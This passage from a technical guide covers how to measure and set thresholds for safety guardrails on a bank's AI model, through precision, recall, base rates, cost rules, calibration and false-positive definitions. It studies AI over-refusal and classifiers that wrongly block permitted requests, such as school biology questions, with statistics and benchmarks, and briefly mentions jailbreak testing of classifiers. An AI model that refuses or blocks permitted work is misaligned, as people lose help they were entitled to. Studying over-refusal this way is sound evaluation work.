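Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. However, a guardrail that flagged everything would top a ranking by recall alone. Qwen3Guard comes first with 84%, but its precision of 69% implies that it flags about 46% of the safe texts. This rate would probably be much lower on questions about bank cards, because all the safe texts came from a dataset built around toxic language.

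### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy counts true negatives, because half of it is the share of allowed requests that pass. A guardrail that flags everything scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, shows that balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, unlike precision and macro-averaged F1.

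The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the guardrail's flags and the true labels. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect guardrail scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. The formula gives 0/0 for a guardrail that flags everything, but Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value.

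Here are four guardrails, first on a balanced test set and then on traffic where 0.1% of requests are harmful. Guardrail B has the same error rates as an example by Chicco and colleagues.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1, balanced set | F1 at 0.1% | MCC at 0.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 8.7% |
| B | 99% | 5% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.9% |
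| C | 80% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 44% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.1% |

A and B have the same balanced accuracy. But out of a million requests, B wrongly flags 49,950 while A wrongly flags 9,990, and B catches only 40 more harmful ones. C scores worse than both on the balanced set but much better on real traffic. However, it misses 200 harmful requests per million, four times as many as A, so a bank that is worried enough about missing them might still choose A.

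MCC is a better single score than F1 if the test data has the same mix as real traffic, but it is a poor way to compare results from different datasets. In another example by Chicco and colleagues, a classifier that gets 80% of each class right has an MCC of 0.3 at a base rate of 5%, while a weaker one that gets 70% right has an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly. Recall, the false-positive rate, and the expected numbers of correct and false flags per day are more useful than either score for choosing a guardrail.

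A team can calculate those numbers even from a test set with the wrong mix. Opitz rescales the counts so that every class is the same size, and the same method works for any other mix. The bank's original test had 100 forbidden and 900 allowed messages. To imitate a base rate of 0.1%, the team multiplies the forbidden counts by 0.01 and the allowed counts by 1.11. The 90 correct flags become 0.9 and the 45 false ones become 50, which gives the precision of 1.8%.

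Rescaling corrects the number of messages in each class but not their difficulty. OpenAI fills its pre-release tests with conversations likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If a bank's test set consists mostly of allowed messages that resemble forbidden ones, it will overstate the false-positive rate. The share of live messages the guardrail flags is a useful check. When harmful messages are very rare, nearly all flags are false, so this share is close to the real false-positive rate.

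### Estimating an unknown base rate

For the same reason, the share of flagged messages is a bad estimate of the base rate. Guardrail A flags 1.09% of traffic when only 0.1% is harmful. The bank could try to correct for this with the formula it used for an LLM judge, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. In the symbols used here, it is

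b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

With exact inputs, the formula gives the correct base rate, (0.01094 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.1%. But if the bank measured f on 10,000 allowed messages and found 100 false flags, the margin of error on that 1% would be about 0.2 percentage points, twice the base rate. If f is really 0.9%, the guardrail flags 0.994% of traffic, and the formula, with f still set to 1%, gives a negative base rate. The danger with an LLM judge was a low Youden's J, but here the estimate fails even though J is 0.94, because the base rate is smaller than the margin of error in f.

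People can label a random sample instead, but they need a large one. Among 10,000 random messages, about 10 would be harmful, and finding 10 is compatible with a base rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating the base rate to within a fifth of its true value would take roughly 96,000 labels.

The guardrail's flags can make the labelling more efficient, but reviewers also have to label some unflagged messages to count the harmful ones it misses. Suppose they take a million messages, of which guardrail A flagged 10,940, and label 1,000 random flagged messages and 9,000 random unflagged ones. They find 87 harmful messages in the first group and none in the second. Each flagged message in the sample represents 10.94 messages, so the 87 represent about 952, an estimated base rate of 0.095%. Each unflagged message represents about 110, so finding one harmful message in that group would have raised the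 estimate to 0.106%.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives every post some chance of selection but samples posts more often if they have many views or a high risk score. Pinterest then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, poor risk scores widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but caused almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the scores made the interval nearly three times as wide.

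Pinterest has an LLM label the samples, which costs about 95% less than human review. But if only 0.1% of content breaks the policy and the LLM wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. A bank could have a person read every message that the LLM labels harmful, which at those rates would be only about 20 in a random sample of 10,000. The person could also read a sample of the other messages to see what the LLM misses.

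User complaints can't replace sampling for estimating how common violations are, because a thief who gets useful advice from the bank's assistant won't report it. Dobi and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the measured share of violations and confirmed user reports.

Once the guardrail is running, the bank can measure precision without knowing the base rate, by having reviewers label a random sample of flags. Before launch there are no flags to label, so the bank has to estimate the base rate. Messages from its existing chat service give a starting point, but a new assistant may attract people who want to see what they can make it do, so it makes sense to calculate precision for a range of base rates. For guardrail A, precision is 0.9% at a base rate of 0.01% and 49% at a base rate of 1%. If the bank only wants to log flags for later review, either precision may be acceptable,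 provided it has enough reviewers. If it wants to block customers automatically, it should first find out where in that range its base rate lies.

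## Setting the threshold: which error costs more

Once the bank has estimated the base rate, it can work out how many misses and wrong blocks to expect at each threshold. The best threshold then depends on how much each kind of error costs.

### The cost rule

Suppose a message has probability p of breaking the policy. If the guardrail blocks it, there is a probability of 1 − p that the block is a mistake, which costs c_FP. If the guardrail lets it through, there is a probability of p that this is a mistake, which costs c_FN. Blocking is cheaper on average when

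(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Solving for p gives the rule. The guardrail should flag the message when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Say a wrong block costs the bank $5, mostly for the phone call that follows. Most missed requests for help with fraud cause no loss, but one in a hundred leads to a loss of $50,000, so a miss costs $500 on average. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 500), or about 1%. The bank should block any message with more than a 1% chance of breaking the policy, even though nearly all the messages just above that threshold are harmless. A threshold of 50% would be right only if a miss cost the same as a wrong block.

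c_FN and c_FP both depend on what happens after a flag. c_FN is how much worse it is to miss a harmful message than to catch it, so it is small if the bank only logs flags and reads them a week later. If the bank reroutes flagged messages to a weaker model instead of blocking them, c_FP falls, and the threshold should fall too.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the messages that score 0.3 are harmful. The message from the customer who lost $200 scored 0.3. Treating that score as a probability would mean blocking the message, because 0.3 is far above 1%. But it would also mean that three in ten messages like hers break the policy, which is hard to believe when only one message in a thousand does overall.

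A guardrail can be well calibrated on its test set and badly calibrated on live traffic, because the base rates differ. The correction uses odds:

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in the test set)

If half of the test messages were harmful, the odds that a message was harmful were 1 to 1 in the test set, compared with 1 to 999 in real traffic. The customer's score of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 in the test set, which become a probability of about 0.04% in real traffic, so her message passes. The bank should set its threshold at about 0.91, the score that corresponds to a real probability of 1%. This correction assumes that the harmful and allowed messages in the test each resemble their real counterparts.

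Some guardrails return a label instead of a score. Llama Guard 3, for example, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) computed a score from that token's probability. If the token is "unsafe", the score is its probability, and if it is "safe", the score is 1 minus its probability. A message that gets "safe" with probability 0.9 scores 0.1. A team that reads only the label is in effect using a threshold of about 0.5, which treats both errors as equally serious, perhaps without having discussed it.

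Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from real probabilities. An evaluator sorts messages into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of messages that are harmful, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. (Some versions compare the model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right.) Suppose 900 messages average a score of 2% and 1% are harmful, while another 100 average a score of 80% and 60% are harmful. The ECE is only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percentage points, even though the high scores are 20 points too high on average.

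ECE has another weakness when harm is rare. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, a guardrail that gave every message a score of 0.1% would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

Choi and colleagues report an ECE of 5.4% for ExpGuard, their guardrail for finance, medicine and law, and 19.7% for Llama Guard 3, both on prompts from their own test. On one public set of responses, ExpGuard's ECE was 25.0%. Even 5.4 points is large relative to a 1% threshold, so the bank shouldn't simply set the guardrail's cutoff to 0.01.

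The bank can check the threshold by labelling several hundred messages that scored just above it. If about 1% of them are harmful, the threshold is right for the bank's costs. If 5% are, the threshold is too high, because messages a little below it are probably still worth blocking. This check also works with uncalibrated scores, as long as a higher score means a message is more likely to be harmful.

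Public comparisons of AI models have also begun to reward calibration. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the headline score of its Decision Index to do so. A right answer earns more than 50 points out of 100 and a wrong one fewer than 50, and the model's confidence in its answer determines how far from 50 the score falls.

### Comparing two settings

Most teams can skip probabilities and compare the errors at a few candidate thresholds. Setting A is guardrail A from the previous section, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting B is the same guardrail with a higher threshold, which gives a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, they do this:

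| | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Allowed requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Setting B | 800 | 200 | 500 |

Setting A prevents 150 more misses than setting B but causes about 9,490 more wrong blocks, or about 63 for each miss prevented. It is the better setting only if a miss costs more than 63 times as much as a wrong block. At $500 per miss and $5 per wrong block, the ratio is 100, so setting A is cheaper, with a total cost of about $75,000 against $102,500. If a wrong block costs $10 instead, because some customers close their accounts, setting B is cheaper, at $105,000 against $125,000. The bank therefore has to know its costs to within a factor of two, and it may well not know them that precisely.

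Fortunately, many applications are further from the line. The table adds two extreme options, having no guardrail and blocking everything:

| What a miss costs, in wrong blocks | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.6 | No guardrail |
| 0.6 to 63 | Setting B |
| 63 to about 19,800 | Setting A |
| More than about 19,800 | Block everything |

The last row means that the bank shouldn't offer the service at all with this guardrail.

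This comparison is the cost rule in another form. Setting A flags 9,640 messages that setting B lets through, and 150 of those, or 1.6%, are harmful. If a miss is 63 times as bad as a wrong block, the rule also gives a threshold of 1.6%. The choice between the settings depends on the share of harmful messages among the extra ones that setting A flags. Setting A's overall precision of 8.7% makes its lower threshold look better than it is, because that figure includes the 800 harmful messages that setting B also catches.

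The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If 1% of requests were harmful, setting A would break even if a miss were only about 6 times as bad as a wrong block. At 0.01%, a miss would have to be 633 times as bad.

### Which metric for which decision

F1 would choose setting B whatever the costs, with a score of 0.70 against 0.16. F-beta is a version of F1 that lets the team give misses more weight:

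F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Here TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, misses and wrong blocks. With β = 1, this is F1. The popular choice of β = 2 gives each miss the weight of four wrong blocks. That is far below the bank's ratio of 100, and setting B still scores higher (0.75 against 0.32).

Making β² equal to the cost ratio works approximately. Setting A scores higher than setting B on F-beta once β² passes about 50, but its total cost is lower only once the cost ratio passes 63. The two thresholds differ because F-beta's denominator depends on how many messages the guardrail flags, while total cost is a sum over the errors. A team that knows the cost ratio well enough to choose β may as well calculate the cost.

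Other metrics cover all thresholds at once. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random allowed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area doesn't depend on the base rate.

The ROC area can mislead when harm is rare, because it gives most of its weight to false-positive rates that nobody would accept. One guardrail might score 10% of allowed messages above every harmful one and the other 90% below, perhaps because that 10% contain many words like "stolen" and "fraud". Its ROC area is 0.9, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches no harmful messages. A second guardrail scores 60% of harmful messages above every allowed one and the remaining 40% no better than chance. Its ROC area is 0.8, but it catches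 just over 60% of harmful messages at the same false-positive rate, so the bank should choose the second.

The area under a precision-recall curve gives more weight to the messages ranked most likely to be harmful, where false positives lower precision most. Random guessing gives an area of about the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, so results from test sets with different shares aren't comparable. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts to make a guardrail called TWGuard, and the area rose from 0.654 to 0.970. One in five test prompts was unsafe, so guessing would have scored about 0.2. Moving the threshold doesn't change the area, so the increase shows that fine-tuning improved how the model ranks messages. On traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, both models' areas would be lower.

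When the bank already knows how many wrong blocks it can accept, the most useful figure is recall at that false-positive rate. ExpGuard catches 86.2% of harmful prompts in its own test at a rate of 1%, and 86.5% of the financial ones. Choi and colleagues also give its recall at 5% and at its default setting. Assuming a base rate of 0.1%, it is possible to calculate what each step down in threshold would buy in a million requests:

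| False-positive rate | Recall | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra wrong blocks | Wrong blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.2% | 862 | 9,990 | 12 |
| 2.4% (default) | 89.5% | 33 | about 14,000 | about 420 |
| 5% | 91.3% | 18 | about 26,000 | about 1,440 |

The first step adds few false alarms. The second adds too many to be justified at a ratio of 100, so ExpGuard's default setting is too strict for this bank if the bank's traffic resembles the test data.

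That condition may well not hold. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts in the finance, medicine and law part of ExpGuard's training data, and the same process produced the test prompts, though people with banking experience checked the financial labels. On five public test sets, ExpGuard's average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 58.1%, and on one of them it was 36.9%. The other guardrails did worse on average, but a bank that expected 86% recall and got 58% would miss three times as many harmful requests as it had planned for.

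Fixing the false-positive rate also shows whether a better F1 comes from a better model or just from a different threshold. On responses in the same test, ExpGuard has an F1 of 92.7% and an older guardrail called WildGuard has 77.4%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, both catch 64.2% of unsafe responses, and at 5% ExpGuard has a modest lead, with 86.6% against 82.0%. Much of the difference in F1 therefore comes from their default thresholds, at which ExpGuard wrongly flags 6.8% of safe responses and WildGuard 1.1%.

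| Metric | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Which threshold to use |
| F-beta | Which threshold to use for a review queue, if nobody can put a figure on the costs |
| ROC area | Whether a model's scores separate harmful from allowed messages at all |
| Precision-recall area | Which of several models ranks rare harmful messages best on the same test set |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Which guardrail to choose when the number of wrong blocks has a limit |
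| Expected calibration error | Whether to apply the cost rule directly to the scores |

### The case for recall first

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guardrail models by recall, without calculating error costs, because they consider missing unsafe content worse than flagging safe content. They call models that miss most unsafe content dangerously conservative, and say a recall of 25% is too low however high the precision.

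The argument is attractive, since a wrong block usually costs a customer a few minutes and a miss can ruin someone. But choosing the model with the highest recall takes more than that one premise. It needs all of these to be true:

1. A miss does more damage than a wrong block.
2. It does enough damage to outweigh all the extra wrong blocks that higher recall brings.
3. The harm will happen unless the guardrail stops it.
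4. The model with the highest recall on the benchmark also has the highest recall on the application's own harmful requests.

One of the paper's own choices shows how large an assumption the second premise is. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which raised the model's recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and moved it from tenth place to first. But its precision fell from 89% to 69%, which implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%.

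On the benchmark, where more than half the texts are unsafe, this was a good trade because each extra catch brought slightly less than one extra false flag. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same two settings would produce about 1,050 extra false flags per extra catch. That is probably a large overestimate for a bank, because the benchmark's safe texts come from a toxicity dataset. When Chu and colleagues tried the same settings on Taiwanese prompts, the false-positive rate rose only from roughly 1.3% to 3.9%. If recall also rose by 37 points there, each extra catch would bring about 70 extra false flags at the 0.1% base rate. Treating "controversial" as unsafe is therefore a close call for a bank with a cost ratio of 100, and the benchmark results aren't enough to decide it.

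The fourth premise is also doubtful. Qwen3Guard ranks first overall, but it caught only 55% of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The next four models in the ranking caught all 154. Harsh and colleagues also removed texts about weapons, cybercrime and financial crime to test a narrower idea of safety. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a bank can learn almost nothing from the ranking about how well these models catch fraud.

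Calling a model conservative can also be misleading because its recall depends on the threshold, which many teams can change. In Choi and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma caught 10% of harmful prompts at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe ones. With a lower threshold that allowed a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 55%, which removed about half of its misses. That is still well below ExpGuard's 91%, so ShieldGemma is a weak guardrail for these subjects.

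### The case for a false-positive budget

The opposite approach is to decide first how many wrong blocks are acceptable, then choose the guardrail that catches the most harm within that limit. Chu and colleagues include the false-positive rate among their main metrics because, in their experience running guardrails, false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

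A budget has practical advantages. The bank can measure the false-positive rate before launch without knowing the base rate, and it can count the phone calls that wrong blocks cause. The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate because it depends on what a thief does next. Staff may also switch off a guardrail that blocks too much, which reduces its recall to zero.

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 messages a day and the call centre can handle 50 wrongly blocked customers a day. The guardrail can then block at most 50 of the nearly 100,000 messages that should be allowed, or 0.05%, which leads to setting B. If 100 messages a day are harmful, setting B misses 20 of them.

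F1 would be a poor guide to staying within such a budget. Chu and colleagues trained one version of TWGuard on data in which 7% of prompts were unsafe and another on data in which half were. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.965 and 0.962. But the first version caught 94.0% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones, while the second caught 96.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. If 0.1% of prompts were unsafe, the second version would wrongly block about 330 more safe prompts for each extra unsafe one it caught. That estimate is very rough, because the two versions differed on only four safe prompts and three unsafe ones. The 0.2% is a single mistake in 532 safe prompts, and the true rate could be as high as 1%.

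Anyone who sets a budget is still making an assumption about costs, even if they don't write it down. Moving the bank from setting B to setting A would prevent 15 misses a day, saving $7,500, and add about 950 wrong blocks, costing about $4,750. On these figures, the budget is too tight and the bank should hire more staff. The budget is right only if the cost of each wrong block rises steeply once the call centre is full, for example because customers with stolen cards then can't get through. That may well be true, but the bank should check this before accepting 15 more misses a day.

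### Four applications

Neither approach suits every product. The table shows the weakest premise of the recall-first argument in each case.

| Application | Premise that fails | How to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant that people might ask for help with weapons | The best model on a general benchmark is the best on these requests | Require a minimum recall on weapons requests, then reduce wrong blocks |
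| Bank assistant | A miss always outweighs the extra wrong blocks | Use a separate threshold for each part of the policy |
| Children's tutor | A miss always does more damage than a wrong block | Use a low threshold, but pass signs of distress to an adult |
| Internal coding tool | The harm will happen unless the guardrail stops it | Set a false-positive budget first |

For weapons, most of the recall-first argument holds. Suppose only one missed answer in 100,000 contributes to an attack, and the attack does $10 billion of damage. Each miss then costs $100,000 on average, which is 20,000 times the $5 cost of a wrong block. If ten requests in a million are of this kind, setting A beats setting B whenever a miss costs more than about 6,300 times as much as a wrong block, so A is clearly better here. A false-positive budget set by staffing would be a bad way to make this decision. But the bank's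 estimate of $5 may be too low for a scientist who loses a day's work, which is a good reason to reroute flagged biology questions, as Anthropic does, instead of blocking them. The team also needs a test set about weapons, since the 14-model benchmark doesn't cover them.

The bank's policy covers harms of very different sizes. In the running example, helping with fraud is as bad as 100 wrong blocks, which justifies setting A. Giving one piece of investment advice might be as bad as 10, which justifies setting B if such requests are equally rare. A single threshold would be too lenient on fraud or too strict on investments. Separate thresholds require a guardrail that scores each category and an estimate of each category's base rate.

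A guardrail for a children's tutor should put recall first for sexual content and instructions for self-harm, because a child is easily hurt and a blocked joke hardly matters. But a child may also write that someone at home is hitting her. If the guardrail misclassifies this as violent content and answers with a refusal, the wrong block is a safety failure, possibly a worse one than most misses. Raising the threshold to avoid this would let more harmful content through. It is better to keep the threshold low and send such messages to a teacher or counsellor instead of refusing, though someone must then be available to read them.

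For a coding tool used only by a company's own engineers, harmful output usually has to get past other checks, such as a colleague's review before the code runs, and the engineer could find most of it in public documentation anyway. Wrong blocks are a constant nuisance. If 2,000 engineers send 50 requests a day each, setting A wrongly blocks about 1,000 requests a day and setting B about 50. Many of these would be ordinary questions about killing a process or testing the company's own defences. The argument changes if the tool can run commands itself, because it could delete a database before anyone reviews the command. Those commands need their own guardrail with a much lower threshold.

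### What a weight assumes about costs

Composite scores combine the two kinds of error into one number, and the weight in the formula sets how much each kind counts relative to the other. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index, which averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests. Including harmless requests stops a model from getting the highest score by refusing everything.

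The index favours refusals because it covers only requests that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. Weighting refusals heavily seems sensible for the requests it does include.

How heavy it really is depends on the base rate. In an ordinary weighted average, let w be the weight on refusing harmful requests and b the base rate. The average ranks models by their expected cost only if

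c_FN / c_FP = w / (1 − w) × (1 − b) / b

If w is two thirds and half of all requests are harmful, the score counts a miss as twice as bad as a wrong refusal. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same w makes a miss about 2,000 times as bad, and even equal weights give a ratio of 999. Matching the bank's ratio of 100 at that base rate would require a w of about 9%, which would look far too lenient on a safety leaderboard.

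The index could still suit requests for help with a chemical weapon, where a miss could easily be 2,000 times as bad, but the bank shouldn't use it to choose a model for questions about cards. A model can also do quite well on a weighted average by refusing too much. With a weight of two thirds on refusing harmful requests, a model that refuses everything scores 67%, the same as one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones.

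HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of guardrails, avoids this by using a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × (1 − FPR) × recall / ((1 − FPR) + recall)

FPR is the false-positive rate. A guardrail that blocks everything scores zero. One drawback is that the implied cost ratio changes with the guardrail. For a small change in misses at a base rate of 0.1%, the formula counts each miss as equal to about 1,560 wrong blocks at setting B but only about 1,085 at setting A, although a thief does the same damage at both. HiveTrace keeps the two error rates separate until it calculates the score, so a bank with those rates can use its own costs and base rate instead.

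## What counts as a wrongly blocked request

A bank can't count its guardrail's wrong blocks, or estimate their cost, until it decides which blocks are wrong. Suppose the guardrail blocks three customers. One wants to report a stolen card, another asks how a card skimmer works because she thinks she saw one on a cash machine, and a third asks whether to move his savings into a share fund. Only the stolen-card block is plainly a mistake, though all three customers may feel wronged. The bank may have chosen to block every question about skimmers in case a thief is asking, and its policy forbids investment advice.

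### Three meanings of "false positive"

In the strict sense used so far, only the stolen-card block is a false positive, because the policy allows that message.

The skimmer question falls within a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the operator blocks anyway to let fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a margin so wide that a request must look very clearly safe to pass. A low threshold, such as the bank's 1% under the cost rule, also creates a margin.

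The customer with the savings disagrees with the bank's policy. The guardrail applied that policy as intended, so retraining it won't help him. The bank could change the policy or explain it better in the refusal message.

A bank can create a margin by lowering the threshold or by writing a broader policy. The choice changes the measured error rate even if the guardrail blocks the same messages. Suppose the guardrail blocks 1,000 messages in a month. Of these, 90 break the bank's core rules, 610 concern subjects the bank blocks only as a precaution, and 300 do neither. Customers object to every block except 60 of the 90 that involved a core rule.

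| Who or what decides | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The core rules | 910 | 9% |
| A policy that includes the precautions | 300 | 70% |
| The customers | 940 | 6% |

A vendor could advertise the 70% and a critic could publish the 9% for the same guardrail. The bank can reduce the 300 with a better classifier, but the 610 depend on how cautious it wants to be, which more training data won't settle.

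Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes. Dual use means that a request could serve defenders or attackers.

| Class | Example | What Anthropic intends | How to count a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block | Correct |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it | Block until it can better limit access to people it trusts | Correct under the policy, though a professional may object |
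| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share | Safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging ordinary code | Allow | False positive |

The high-risk class is the hardest to get right because a tester with a contract and a criminal may send the same words. Anthropic notes that the difference is who is asking and with what authority. A classifier that reads only the message has to treat them alike, however well Anthropic trains it.

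### Guardrail blocks and model refusals

A bank customer who gets an apology instead of an answer can't tell whether the guardrail blocked her message or the model refused it. If her request was legitimate, both are over-refusal, but the bank has to fix the guardrail in the first case and the model or its prompt in the second.

Suppose a bank's customers send 10,000 legitimate messages. The guardrail blocks 50, and the model refuses 80 of the 9,950 that reach it, so customers get no help with 130 of them (1.3%). Without the guardrail, the model might also refuse 20 of the 50 blocked messages, which would bring its refusals to 100 rather than 80. The bank can find out how many it would refuse by running the blocked messages through the model in a test.

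A model can rarely over-refuse while separate classifiers still divert many requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reported very low rates of over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias, at a time when classifiers were sending most biology requests to another model. The later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also says that the model rarely over-refused, but Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show how Fable 5.1's own classifiers affect its users.

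Benchmark scores depend on how evaluators treat blocked questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. It ranked much lower when evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%.

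The right score depends on how a team uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus automatically and the app told the user. Software that called the model directly had no fallback by default, so a company that hadn't set one up needed the score that counts refusals as failures.

### How the sample sets the rate

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guardrails that Anthropic trained to stop a model from helping with chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying controlled chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise them to get more varied examples. They then fine-tune one classifier to check inputs and another to check the answer as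 the model writes it, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA.

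All of these figures can be true because the overall rate is an average weighted by traffic:

overall rate = sum over subjects of (share of traffic × rate for that subject)

If one request in 200 were a chemistry question as hard as GPQA's, those questions would add only 0.13 percentage points to the overall rate of wrongly blocked requests, but the guardrail would still wrongly block about a quarter of a chemist's questions. The bank should therefore measure the rate separately for customers who are likely to trigger the guardrail, such as people reporting fraud.

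The 0.38-point increase includes every added refusal, even correct ones, though most were probably wrong if harmful requests were as rare as usual. It was also measured on a later version of the system. The prototype that people spent over 3,000 hours attacking refused far more requests, so it would be misleading to quote its resistance to attack alongside the later version's low refusal rate.

An outside test of Fable 5 shows the effect of the sample even more clearly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports the results for 120 questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects:

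| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The headline rate of 36% is an equally weighted average of the eight subjects, so it would have been 0% if the test had covered only mathematics and 100% if it had covered only high-school biology. The samples are also small, so 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and 0 out of 45 with one as high as nearly 8%.

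Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier meant to catch nearly all biology. The test counts the biology blocks as false positives and concludes that the classifier can't distinguish coursework from research, which matches what students saw. But if the test predates the August update, as the choice of Opus 4.8 for comparison suggests, the school biology blocks were part of the safety margin.

### Tests built from borderline requests

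A random sample of the bank's traffic contains few messages that look dangerous but aren't. Over-refusal benchmarks collect such messages, known as hard negatives.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 450 short prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. The safe prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, such as words with two meanings (killing a computer process) and questions about historical violence. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a process is probably reacting to the word "kill", so XSTest is good for finding what triggers a refusal.

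The bank can't use XSTest to estimate how many customers will be refused. The test contains nothing about disputed payments, and its prompts are much shorter and tidier than a real complaint. Even if a model refuses none of the 250 prompts, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could still be about 1.5%. Developers have also had years to train models on these prompts, so a perfect score is less impressive than it was in 2023.

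OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. They used a language model to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 requests that only look harmful, and had other models check that the results were safe. With so many prompts, evaluators can compare refusal rates by subject. But the models applied a general idea of safety, and a bank's policy might forbid some of the requests they labeled safe. OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because leading models tended to refuse them, so a high refusal rate on this subset is partly a result of how the prompts were chosen.

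Paired prompts test whether a guardrail notices the detail that makes a request harmful. The bank might write this pair:

- How do scammers get people to share a one-time code? I want to warn my father.
- How do I get someone to share a one-time code? I want to get into my father's account.

The guardrail gets the pair right only if it allows the first message and blocks the second. A guardrail that blocks every message about one-time codes gets half of the messages right but none of the pairs. The share of pairs a guardrail gets right can't be calculated from its separate error rates. For example, a guardrail that blocks 70 of 100 forbidden messages and wrongly blocks 40 of their 100 allowed partners could get from 30 to 60 pairs right.

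Pairs don't measure how often users send either message. They can also reward a guardrail for accepting false excuses, since a thief can claim that he wants to warn his father. The bank should include some pairs in which a message gives an excuse but the rest of the message shows that it is false.

### Requests, sessions and users

A rate per request can look tiny while users meet blocks all the time. If a guardrail blocks a share f of requests, independently, the chance of at least one block in a session of n requests is

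session rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Anthropic gives a refusal rate of roughly 0.05% for a later version called Constitutional Classifiers++. At f = 0.05%, 4.9% of 100-request sessions include at least one blocked request.

| Requests in a session | Sessions with a block at 0.05% per request | At 0.38% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

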